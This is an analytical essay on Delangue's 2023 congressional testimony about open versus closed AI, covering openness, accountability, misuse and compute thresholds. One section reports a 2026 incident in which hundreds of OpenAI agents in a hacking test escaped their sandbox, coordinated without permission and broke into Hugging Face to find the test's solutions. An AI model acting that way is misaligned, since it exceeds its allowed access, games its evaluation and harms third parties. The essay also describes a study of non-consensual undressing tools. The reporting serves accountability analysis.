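# Clément Delangue's 2023 testimony to the House Science Committee on open and closed AI development

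## The hearing, its witnesses and what "open" meant

Clément Delangue is the co-founder and chief executive of Hugging Face, an American company that runs a website where people publish and download AI models and datasets. On June 22, 2023, he argued to the US House Science Committee that open science and open-source AI make the technology safer, make its developers easier to hold accountable, and help the United States stay ahead of other countries.

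Delangue made his case both in speech and in writing. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's official record of the hearing, contains his opening speech and the discussion that followed. He and the other four witnesses also filed written statements, which do not always match what they said at the hearing. For instance, the only condition any witness proposed for open release appears in the spoken record but not in that witness's written statement.

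### The setting in June 2023

ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November, came up throughout the two-hour hearing. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, who chaired the committee, mentioned it in his opening remarks. Richard McCormick of Georgia delivered a passage about balancing innovation against national security, then told the room that ChatGPT had written it. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a Senate subcommittee that he agreed with calls for a new agency to regulate AI. Some proposals would have required developers to hold a licence, and ChinaTalk's *The AI Challenge* warned that such a rule, without more detail, seemed incompatible with open-source development.

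The leaders of that same Senate subcommittee had just challenged Meta over the leak of LLaMA, a large language model (a system that learns from huge amounts of text and produces text of its own). In February 2023 Meta had offered the model for download to researchers it approved. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could copy it. On June 6 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and senior Republican of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to prevent a leak, and whether it had considered keeping the model on its own servers. They asked for answers by June 15, a week before the House hearing.

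In their letter, the senators conceded that open access lets more people find and fix weaknesses, and that a few companies could otherwise come to dominate the field. They also acknowledged that people had misused ChatGPT even though it was closed. They worried more about abuse after release, because OpenAI can change ChatGPT when someone abuses it, but nobody can recall a copy of LLaMA. They reported that LLaMA wrote a note in which a swindler poses as someone's son and asks for money, and that ChatGPT refused. This compares a finished product with a raw research model, so it shows less about openness than they suggested. They also noted, more convincingly, that OpenAI had published more about the testing of its closed models than Meta had about LLaMA. A company can therefore give away a model and still tell the public little about it.

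VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat to open-source* reported that experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI in general. Zuckerberg declined to comment beyond reaffirming Meta's commitment to open science. Nobody mentioned LLaMA by name at the House hearing.

The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology listed six questions for the day in its *Hearing Charter* (2023), a ten-page background paper, and one concerned the "opportunities and risks of open-source AI systems". The committee credited many of the field's advances to code, datasets, research papers and models that anyone could use and modify. It also described how some companies had become less open. OpenAI had released its language model GPT-2 in 2019 but kept the successors, GPT-3 and GPT-4, closed, and companies that made this kind of change gave the danger of large-scale misuse as their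 main reason. The charter includes estimated training costs of about $43,000 for GPT-2, $4 million for GPT-3 and over $100 million for GPT-4. A company that has spent $100 million on a model also has a commercial reason to keep it closed.

### The witnesses and their interests

In the order in which they spoke, the witnesses were:

- Jason Matheny, president and chief executive of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. He had earlier directed the US intelligence community's advanced research agency and worked on technology policy in the White House. As Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, told the committee, RAND runs four federally funded research centres concerned with national and homeland security.
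- Shahin Farshchi, a general partner at Lux Capital, a venture capital firm with $5 billion under management. Farshchi (2023), in *Written Testimony Before the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology*, disclosed that Lux had invested in Hugging Face and in MosaicML, a company that gave its customers entire language models to keep.
- Delangue, for Hugging Face.
- Rumman Chowdhury, a fellow at Harvard who had led Twitter's team on machine-learning ethics and founded a company that audited algorithms. She was helping to organise a public contest in red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses, and she asked Congress to pay for more work of this sort.
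- Dewey Murdick, executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, and a former chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security.

Two of the five witnesses had a financial stake in Hugging Face. When Lucas introduced Delangue, he mentioned that the company had raised over $100 million and that Lux had led its latest round.

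Hugging Face would have little to offer if every developer kept its models to itself. The public collection draws users, and the company earns money from some of them. Its *Hub documentation* lists a paid subscription for individuals and plans for teams and large companies. Delangue was therefore describing a policy that would help his business, though that doesn't make his arguments wrong.

In his speech, Delangue said that 15,000 organisations used the platform, which hosted over 200,000 open models, 50,000 open datasets and 100,000 applications. He said users had added 5,000 models in the previous week. For 2025, Hugging Face (2026) reported some 13 million users, who had made public over 2 million models and at least half a million datasets. A newer version of the Hub documentation lists over 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 2 million applications, but the dataset figure is uncertain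 because another version gives 1.5 million. The model count is about fifteen times what Delangue reported, but it measures uploads, many of which are small variations on somebody else's model.

### Degrees of openness

Delangue usually defended open science and open source together, and the committee's charter grouped research papers with downloadable models. Open science, as distinct from open source, means publishing research methods and findings so that anyone can build on them. Google researchers did this in 2017 with *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI then used the published design to build ChatGPT, whose inner workings it keeps private. Delangue brought up this history with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, who replied that he had no objection to open research but was puzzled about how America could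 lead if competitors could copy the finished models.

Most of the argument about the models themselves concerns their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whether or not its developer also publishes the training data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service. Strictly speaking, open-source AI requires more than open weights, because people must be free to use, study, change and share the components. In 2023 many speakers used "open source" for open-weight models too.

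Both the charter and Delangue's written statement cite Irene Solaiman for a more detailed account. She worked at Hugging Face, so the committee took its scale from an employee of a witness's company, though her account is fairly even-handed. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) looks at systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 and describes six levels of access. One is access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers.

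| Level | What outsiders get | Solaiman's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access; they may not know that the system exists | DeepMind's Gopher, Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Successive releases over a set period | GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own site or app | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | Requests from their own software, sometimes further training | GPT-3 |
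| Downloadable | The model to run themselves, without parts such as the training data | OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every component, with basic documentation | BLOOM, GPT-J |

Further down the table, outside researchers can examine more of a model and the developer has less control over it. At the hosted and API levels, the developer can watch for suspicious use, limit the number of requests and cut off users' access. Someone who has downloaded a model can remove its safety filters, and the developer may never find out. The order is not exact, because staged release describes when a model is released, and GPT-2, which was released in stages, ended up downloadable.

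Solaiman also sorts what a developer might release into three overlapping groups: the model itself, material that helps outsiders judge its risks (training data, test results), and material that helps them rebuild it (training code, settings). Developers hold these back to protect privacy or intellectual property, to prevent misuse, or to stay ahead of competitors.

Developers can also gate a hosted service, an API or a download, which means making users request access or accept conditions first. Solaiman called gating unreliable for downloads, because a researcher with permission can pass the weights on to someone without it. Her example was the image generator Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI put online as a hosted service in 2022 before releasing the weights. The weights leaked after 12 days. Her paper came out in February 2023, the same month Meta released LLaMA to approved researchers.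 She still thought gates were worth having because they create some barrier.

Four models came up often in that summer's arguments, and by June 2023 they stood at different points on this scale. BLOOM was fully open, developed in public by BigScience, a research community of over 1,000 people in which Hugging Face took part. OPT, an earlier Meta model, was downloadable. So was LLaMA, which Meta meant for approved researchers but anybody could get in practice. GPT-4 came out a month after Solaiman's paper and belongs with the hosted and API systems. The senators and the House committee both correctly called it closed, because OpenAI kept the weights. But the public could question GPT-4 and publish what they found, which nobody outside DeepMind could do with Gopher.

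People use "open source" to mean different things. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) says the term ordinarily covers fully open models and those anyone can download. By that standard, LLaMA was not open source as Meta intended to release it, though the senators and VentureBeat both called it open source. The paper adds that the benefits and risks depend on which components a developer publishes, so the label alone gives little information about either.

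Three years later, the terms "open" and "closed" are still criticized. *Why open AI systems are actually closed and why this matters* (2024) argues that claims about open AI are often imprecise and often borrow ideas from open-source software that do not fit. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) make a similar criticism of the legal debate, which they find stuck on a choice between open and closed. Solaiman's scale has lasted better than that binary. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) starts from the scale but notes that it describes decisions developers make about their own systems, and proposes that regulators administer the levels of access instead.

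Solaiman has since added a second question about whether people can use what a developer has released. An open-weight model is no use to someone without the hardware to run it, while a closed model with a simple chat window can reach millions of people, including criminals. Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, names cost, ease of use and usefulness (whether the model handles a less common language, for example) as the factors that make an available model accessible. Publishing weights therefore does less for small users than Delangue's speech implied, and withholding them does less to stop misuse than the senators hoped.

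### Where the five witnesses stood

At least one of the four other witnesses, Chowdhury, criticized closed systems more bluntly than Delangue did. Chowdhury (2023), in *Submitted Written Testimony for Full Committee Hearing of the House of Representatives*, called purely closed, "black-box" systems "irresponsible", because outsiders cannot independently check how they affect people. She proposed giving researchers and auditors access, which a company can do without releasing its weights to the public, so she did not necessarily agree with Delangue's solution.

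Farshchi came closest to Delangue's position. He warned that a few firms with closed models and vast computing power were entrenching themselves, and in his written statement he urged Congress to be suspicious when a company cites competition or safety to justify revealing little. Given Lux's investments, his support is weaker independent evidence than Chowdhury's. Murdick hardly discussed the question. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick* (2023), he asked for better shared resources, including open-source and pretrained models, and complained that companies often release software of every kind without thorough testing.

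Matheny was the only witness who proposed a condition on open release. When Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, asked how to keep basic research open without endangering national security, Matheny said the government should require red teaming and evaluation before anyone publishes the largest models. His written statement recommends testing large models before deployment and has no separate rule for open ones.

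Delangue did not ask for everything to be fully open. In *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023), he admitted that a fully open system can attract malicious actors. He proposed what he called ethical openness: open release combined with documentation, technical limits on access and community moderation. His example of a technical limit was gating in the written testimony and staged release in his speech. Neither is compatible with full openness on his colleague's scale, where a fully open system cannot have a gate. He and Matheny both accepted that some models need precautions before or during release. But Matheny wanted the government to require tests of the largest models themselves, whereas Delangue told Lucas that regulation should concentrate on particular uses and sectors where the risks are greater.

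## Does openness make AI developers accountable?

Delangue argued that openness makes AI developers easier to hold to account because it gives outsiders the access they need to find faults that a company's own staff miss. He said in his written statement that access to models and training data lets researchers and users conduct audits, while illegal or harmful data can stay hidden from them in a closed system.

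Chowdhury gave the best evidence for the first step. She told Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, that her team at Twitter had held a public contest to find biases in software that cropped photographs. Entrants found two problems that her team of PhDs hadn't thought of: adding one dot to a picture could change the crop, and the software tended to crop out people wearing camouflage. Delangue told Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat, that shared models and datasets let people report biases the builders wouldn't see, but he gave no example.

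His conclusion holds only if someone who finds a fault can also make the developer act on it. Twitter had invited its critics and had reasons to listen. A stranger who finds a fault in a downloaded model can publish it, but the developer needn't reply. Murdick came closer to this problem when he asked, in his written statement, for changes to the rules on who is responsible when software fails, especially the licence agreements that free companies from responsibility.

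### Two kinds of black box

Delangue said in his speech that open science and open source prevent "black box systems", meaning systems that their owners keep secret. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, used the same phrase for a different problem. According to the committee's record, she said of large models, "Even the creators don't fully understand what they're doing."

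Publishing a model's weights lets anyone inspect them, but it doesn't yet give an auditor an explanation of the model's behavior. A large model has billions of weights, and reading them all wouldn't show why it answered one question and refused another. Release does help researchers who work on this problem, because they need the weights to trace and alter the calculations inside a model.

### The watermark

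Delangue gave two main examples of how openness had helped safety. One was a watermark for AI-written text, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but a computer can detect. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland described it in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023).

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score makes a token more likely to come next. The Maryland method uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then adds a small bonus to the green scores, which makes the model pick green tokens more often when several words fit but changes little when only one does.

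Someone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists from the text alone and count the green tokens. Suppose the text has T tokens, of which G are green, and the green list always holds a fraction γ of the vocabulary. Ordinary text should contain about γT green tokens, and the detector measures how far the text departs from that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With 200 tokens and lists of equal size, ordinary text should have about 100 green tokens. A text with 129 is more than four standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance roughly once in 30,000 texts.

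The researchers used Meta's OPT because their watermark required changing the model's scores for possible next tokens before it picked one, which someone who sees only ChatGPT's finished text can't do. They generated text with a small version of OPT and used a version about twice as large to check whether the watermark made the writing worse.

Delangue overstated the case when he said in his speech that some of this work is possible only with open models and open datasets. A company can change the scores in its own closed model, and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, publicly described a watermark for its models in November 2022. Open models did let the University of Maryland team build a watermark without OpenAI's permission, and let other people try to break it. In a follow-up study that Delangue's statement also cites, the team found that after people had paraphrased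 the text, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to recognise the watermark.

The watermark is therefore good evidence that outsiders can do safety research on open models, but weak evidence that openness makes developers accountable, since the research didn't make Meta answer for anything. A company with a closed model is also better placed to use the watermark, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out.

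### The Stanford scores

Delangue's other example was BLOOM, which he said Stanford had assessed as the model most compliant with the European Union's AI Act. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford published the study, *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, on June 15, 2023, a week before the hearing. They scored ten providers from 0 to 4 on each of twelve requirements that they could check from public information. The requirements covered training data, computing power and energy use, the model's abilities, risks and test results, and how the provider deployed it.

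| Model | Provider | Score out of 48 | Weights in June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | BigScience | 36 | Public |
| GPT-NeoX | EleutherAI | 29 | Public |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 27 | Closed |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 25 | Closed |
| Command | Cohere | 23 | Closed |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Stability AI | 22 | Public |
| LLaMA | Meta | 21 | For approved researchers, then leaked |
| Jurassic-2 | AI21 Labs | 8 | Closed |
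| Claude | Anthropic | 7 | Closed |
| Luminous | Aleph Alpha | 5 | Closed |

The top two models were open and the bottom three were closed, which fits Delangue's argument. But GPT-4 and PaLM 2 both outscored Stable Diffusion and LLaMA, so publicly available weights didn't guarantee a good score. Open developers did best on data and computing power, where EleutherAI got 19 points out of 20. Closed developers tended to do better on the deployment requirements, where Google got 11 out of 12. In his written statement, Delangue mentioned EleutherAI's lead on disclosure but not the closed developers' generally better results on deployment. He also wrote that BLOOM scored above 75%, when it scored exactly 75%.

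Hugging Face had led the BLOOM project. Delangue made the connection clear in his written statement, which refers to "Hugging Face's BigScience", but in his opening speech he called BLOOM only "an open model". He told Lee later in the hearing that his company had participated. The Stanford team graded companies against a draft that the European Parliament had adopted only the day before the study came out, and no company had to comply with it yet. The scores also measured what providers had published, so a closed company could have raised its score by publishing more about its data and tests without releasing its weights.

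Delangue wrote that all AI systems need documentation, however open they are, partly because it leaves a record for reviewers. Hugging Face encouraged its users to write model cards, which briefly describe a model and its limits, and he reported that there were over 250,000 of them.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a later project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. In its third edition, from December 2025, the average was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM, which publishes the weights of its Granite models, came first with 95. But Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had also published weights, all scored below the average.

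### Which books went into the model

Training data is the hardest test of Delangue's argument, because he made a specific claim about it. Darrell Issa, a California Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for copyright, asked whether a company could absorb every published book and call it fair use, the American legal doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Delangue compared Hugging Face to a library. He said society should accept the use of this material for open science and open source, which serve the public good, but should treat private, commercial uses differently. He also called openness "some sort of a solution", because nobody can tell which copyrighted works a black-box system was trained on.

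The library comparison is weak because many open models have licences that allow commercial use, so a company can put a model trained for the public good into a product soon after its release.

The claim about transparency holds only if the developer publishes the data, or at least a list of it. Most open-weight models don't come with either. Meta's February 2023 research paper on LLaMA listed the model's training sources, including a collection of books called Books3. That July, the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta and cited the list in their complaint. Later that month Meta released Llama 2, whose weights were much easier to get, but described its training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources.

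Weights can still give some clues about what a model was trained on. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues measured how likely models were to reproduce passages from particular books, and found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books, such as the first Harry Potter, almost in full. But the models had not memorised most of the books tested, so this method can't produce a complete list of the training books. When Lofgren asked whether copyrighted works could be identified after training, Chowdhury said it was difficult but possible, and mentioned image matching.

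The final EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and it does not exempt open-source developers from this requirement. Such a summary addresses Issa's question more directly than releasing weights does.

### Access without release

Chowdhury accepted the first two steps of Delangue's argument, but her plan for access without public release casts doubt on the third.

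In her written statement, Chowdhury asked the United States to match Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers access to data from large online platforms. She also asked it to match Britain's announcement that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would open models to the British government. She expected companies to object that access would endanger privacy, security and trade secrets. In response, she proposed privacy-enhancing technologies, which let someone analyse sensitive data without getting a copy of it. She called the companies' worry "increasingly a concern of the past", which was optimistic, because governments were still running prize contests to improve these technologies.

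Chowdhury also wanted legal protection for people who test systems without an invitation. The Justice Department had promised not to prosecute good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, but she pointed out that companies could still sue them and that state laws were often vaguer than the federal one. Lofgren suggested that non-commercial testers might register with the government. Chowdhury thought that would be a great start, provided someone checked that they were non-commercial.

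The same recommendation covered red teaming, which she wanted to open to the public. Companies usually invited experts to test a model in private and then decided how much to disclose. She was helping to organise a contest at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, that would let thousands of people attack most of the major language models, open and closed. The project had White House support but relied on volunteers and on corporate and nonprofit money.

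Murdick's proposals dealt with AI systems already in use. He wanted a record of harms from AI, built from voluntary and mandatory reports, and more independent auditing. He also wanted officials to inquire into the data and models behind high-stakes decisions, such as the algorithms courts use in sentencing, but admitted in his speech that nobody yet knew how to request this information properly.

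Access of this kind can also cover things a release usually leaves out, such as training data, usage records and models a company never intends to publish. Its weakness is that someone, often the company under examination, has to grant it. People who have downloaded a model can test it for as long as they like without having to show the developer their results first.

### The attack on Hugging Face

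In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own by running software) broke into Hugging Face's systems. When the company announced the attack on July 16, it didn't know whose agents they were. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

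Hugging Face used language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial services, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. So it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. That gave the company a good account of what the attacker had done, but it still couldn't tell whether the attacker had used a closed or an open-weight model.

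On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had been running on its own models, with reduced safeguards, during a test of hacking ability. They had escaped from an environment meant to isolate them, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions. An internal research model that OpenAI had never planned to release was mainly responsible, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

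The public learned the rest slowly. Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that by July 29, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report and OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original announcement. OpenAI published a full technical report and a summary on August 26. In the summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it disclosed that an internal team had noticed agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet in late May, and that the people who handled a related security incident in early July hadn't known how significant this was. In its July announcement, OpenAI had said only that its security team discovered the activity internally. According to its timeline, the alert that led it to the attack came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

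OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had joined a message board that they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. People had previously believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

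The investigators saw far more than Hugging Face could have found alone, including some 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. When they complained that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more. But OpenAI set the scope, which left out the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network and the company's handling of the affair. It could also remove any non-public information beyond the basic terms of the work. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. Even so, the investigators admitted that they had considered whether a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting them, and that this had affected some drafting and editing decisions.

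Delangue drew a familiar lesson from the attack, saying in a statement that OpenAI published with its announcement that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and that it would be solved "in the open". The attack supports the idea that outsiders need to look inside AI companies. It gives much weaker support to releasing weights, because the model chiefly responsible was an unreleased prototype under test, and a rule about what companies publish would not have applied to it. Hugging Face did benefit from using an open-weight model to defend itself, but that benefit is separate from accountability.

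Others took a view closer to Murdick's. In Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), dozens of advocacy groups and academics asked for a congressional investigation and legally binding oversight, because voluntary commitments can't compel a company to take part. METR had documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by major developers' agents, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. A proposal covered by Common Dreams would go further by having Congress set up an investigator with subpoena power, like the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines plane crashes. Such a body could have investigated the events that OpenAI left out of METR's scope.

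### What outside assessors can publish

METR also evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and published a summary in September 2026. In October, it reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report that deals with misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions.

Evaluations like these, and the six days at OpenAI, provide much of what Chowdhury asked for. METR's investigators could study the behaviour of a model that nobody outside OpenAI could download. But OpenAI gave them access voluntarily, and another company could refuse.

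OpenAI's power to redact also limited what readers could check. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. OpenAI allowed only 30 such quotations in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others. Readers have to trust those paraphrases. If the model had been downloadable, they could have run it themselves to check the study, but the weights would not have given them the transcripts.

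## Misuse, safeguards and testing before release

Matheny warned more forcefully than any other witness that people who can download a model to inspect it can also use it to do harm. In his reply to Babin, printed in the House Science Committee's record, he said the largest models might help people develop cyber weapons, biological weapons and massive disinformation attacks, and that researchers were only starting to learn how. He wanted the government to require red teaming before release because nobody can take back such a model once a developer has released it.

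Matheny's proposal would still let developers publish models after testing and release smaller ones as before. But he didn't say who should run the tests or what should happen to a model that did badly. Unless a bad result can stop a release, the rule only produces information. Stopping releases would require an official to decide how much danger is acceptable, which comes close to the licensing that open-source developers feared.

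Matheny's point about recall is hard to dispute. It also applies to closed models if someone steals the weights, and his written statement asked for security requirements in federal contracts to prevent this. His claim about weapons was less certain in 2023. In an experiment RAND published in January 2024, teams planned a biological attack using the internet, and some also had a language model. Having the model made no statistically significant difference to how workable their plans were. That result soon became outdated. By mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had both added precautions to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

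Delangue joined the exchange with Babin a few minutes later. He argued that secrecy slows the United States more than it slows China, but didn't address the weapons.

### Rules on uses or rules on models

Delangue compared AI to software. He told Lucas that because software is used for almost everything, governments regulate its use in particular fields rather than software in general. Chowdhury gave this view some support when she told Jamaal Bowman, a New York Democrat, that existing laws already prohibit certain outcomes whatever technology produces them. A bank that discriminates against borrowers breaks the same law whether a clerk or a model made the decision, and the regulator can easily identify the bank.

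Lucas had just put the same choice to Matheny, who answered that with large models "we may not know enough in advance to specify the use cases", so someone has to test the model itself. Rules on uses also do least to stop the people he was worried about, because making a biological weapon is already a crime and a person willing to commit it won't be deterred by a law about AI.

He also suggested a way to enforce testing without a new agency. The government buys computing from the big cloud companies, and it could write the requirement into those contracts. The companies would then have to impose it on every customer who trained a model on their machines, including those without federal contracts. He told Lieu that the Common Rule, which protects research participants, already spreads from one organisation to another in this way. The plan would not cover developers who own their chips or train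 abroad.

### What Matheny's thresholds would have caught

Matheny separately proposed that companies report their largest projects to the government. He mentioned only one threshold in his speech, but his written statement gives three as examples: clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10^26 operations, and trained models with more than 100 billion parameters (another name for the weights). A company that exceeded any of these thresholds would have to tell the government, but wouldn't need permission to continue. His statement lists testing before deployment separately and gives no threshold for it, so he never said exactly which models counted as "the largest".

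BLOOM shows how the lines work. It has 176 billion parameters, and BigScience trained it on about 366 billion tokens using 384 Nvidia A100 chips in a French public supercomputer. Engineers usually estimate training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training, with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, a multiplication and an addition, and in about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the model. For BLOOM this gives

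6 × (176 × 10^9) × (366 × 10^9) ≈ 3.9 × 10^23

which is about 260 times below Matheny's line. BLOOM's chips fell below the line too, but its parameters were well above it. Because he wanted companies to report the distribution of large models as well as their development, Hugging Face might have had to report BLOOM for hosting it.

The same sums for two later models, LLaMA and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, give a different pattern:

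| | Matheny's line | BLOOM (2022) | LLaMA, largest version (2023) | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000 | 384 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Operations | 10^26 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Parameters | 100 billion | 176 billion | 65 billion | 671 billion |

DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, so the formula takes that smaller figure.

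LLaMA was generally a better model than BLOOM, but it falls below the parameter threshold that BLOOM crosses. Meta had trained LLaMA, the smaller model, on far more text. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do. Compute is a better guide, but Matheny set the compute threshold so high that it would have excluded all three models, including LLaMA, whose leak had alarmed two senators that month. DeepSeek-V3 rivalled the leading closed models of its time with a thirtieth of the compute that would have triggered a report.

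### The thresholds in law

Four months after the hearing, the same compute figure appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The order, issued on October 30, 2023, required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about five times the research group Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

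The order was much more lenient than Matheny about chips. A company had to report a cluster only if it could perform 10^20 operations a second, which would take roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Developers above the compute threshold also had to hand over their red-teaming results. The order took up Matheny's reporting proposal but didn't make release depend on those results, the condition he had described to Babin.

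The order also asked the Commerce Department to study open weights. Its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the study, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at the time or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government watch for risks and prepare to act. This was closer to Delangue's position than to Matheny's, because it left developers free to publish without a federal test.

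President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. A California law signed that September kept the order's threshold of 10^26 operations for determining which developers must publish safety information. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes the later Executive Order 14409 as a significant shift in the government's approach to the most advanced models, and one of the federation's fellows is working on ways to add independent assessment to it.

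The European Union came closest to what Matheny wanted. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and requires the developer to evaluate it, including by red teaming. Open-source models above that threshold are not exempt. The developer can do the testing itself, however, so the law doesn't guarantee that an outsider sees the model before its release.

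### Delangue's safeguards

Delangue advocated ethical openness. In his written statement, he said that any AI system, open or closed, can be misused. He said Hugging Face addresses this by using model cards and gating, and by labeling and moderating content that isn't suitable for everyone. He also recommended safety filters, such as the one that came with Stable Diffusion, and Open Responsible AI Licenses, which forbid certain uses.

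Most of these measures depend on people's goodwill. A model card informs careful users but doesn't stop malicious ones. A licence gives the developer grounds to sue, but only if the developer can identify who misused the model and afford a lawyer. A model whose licence forbids certain uses is also not open source in the strict sense. Moderation doesn't depend on users' goodwill, because Hugging Face can remove a page from its own site without the poster's consent.

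### Undressing tools on Hugging Face

In July 2026, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, tested how well Hugging Face was using that power. The study looked at Spaces, small applications that people can run in a web browser on the company's site, and focused on intimate images of real people made without their consent, which Hugging Face's rules prohibit.

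They examined the safeguards first. On June 25 they collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each, and had a language model read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these checked their outputs, and none checked users' requests. Most of those that checked outputs used Stable Diffusion's filter, which Delangue had recommended to Congress three years earlier.

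A Space without a filter might still be harmless if its model refused such requests, so the researchers tested the models behind nine of the top-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and asked, in six plain words, for a topless version. Seven of the nine complied. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request.

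To learn what people were using the Spaces for, the researchers then set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of an image. In a week they received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. Another language model sorted them, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. About 790 submissions (73%) were sexual. Of those, 83% were requests to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor.

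The 73% is doubtful as a lower bound, though Bouchaud and Semenzin call it one because they hadn't advertised their Spaces as sexual. To protect privacy, they recorded nothing about who sent each request, so a few people could have sent many of them. People looking for undressing tools may also try every new image editor they come across. The researchers also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people. The study is better evidence that such requests are common on these Spaces than that they make up three-quarters of all use. Its finding about safeguards doesn't depend on the week's sample.

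The victims were consistent with Chowdhury's 2023 testimony to the committee that women and people of color were the main targets of deepfake photos. She also urged members to concentrate on harms that were already happening. Matheny's proposals would have done little in this case, since image-editing models are usually far smaller than the ones he wanted to test.

### How the company responded

WIRED, which first reported the study, said Hugging Face didn't answer numerous questions about its moderation. Some pages that promoted undressing services disappeared after the magazine got in touch, though it couldn't confirm that its questions were the reason.

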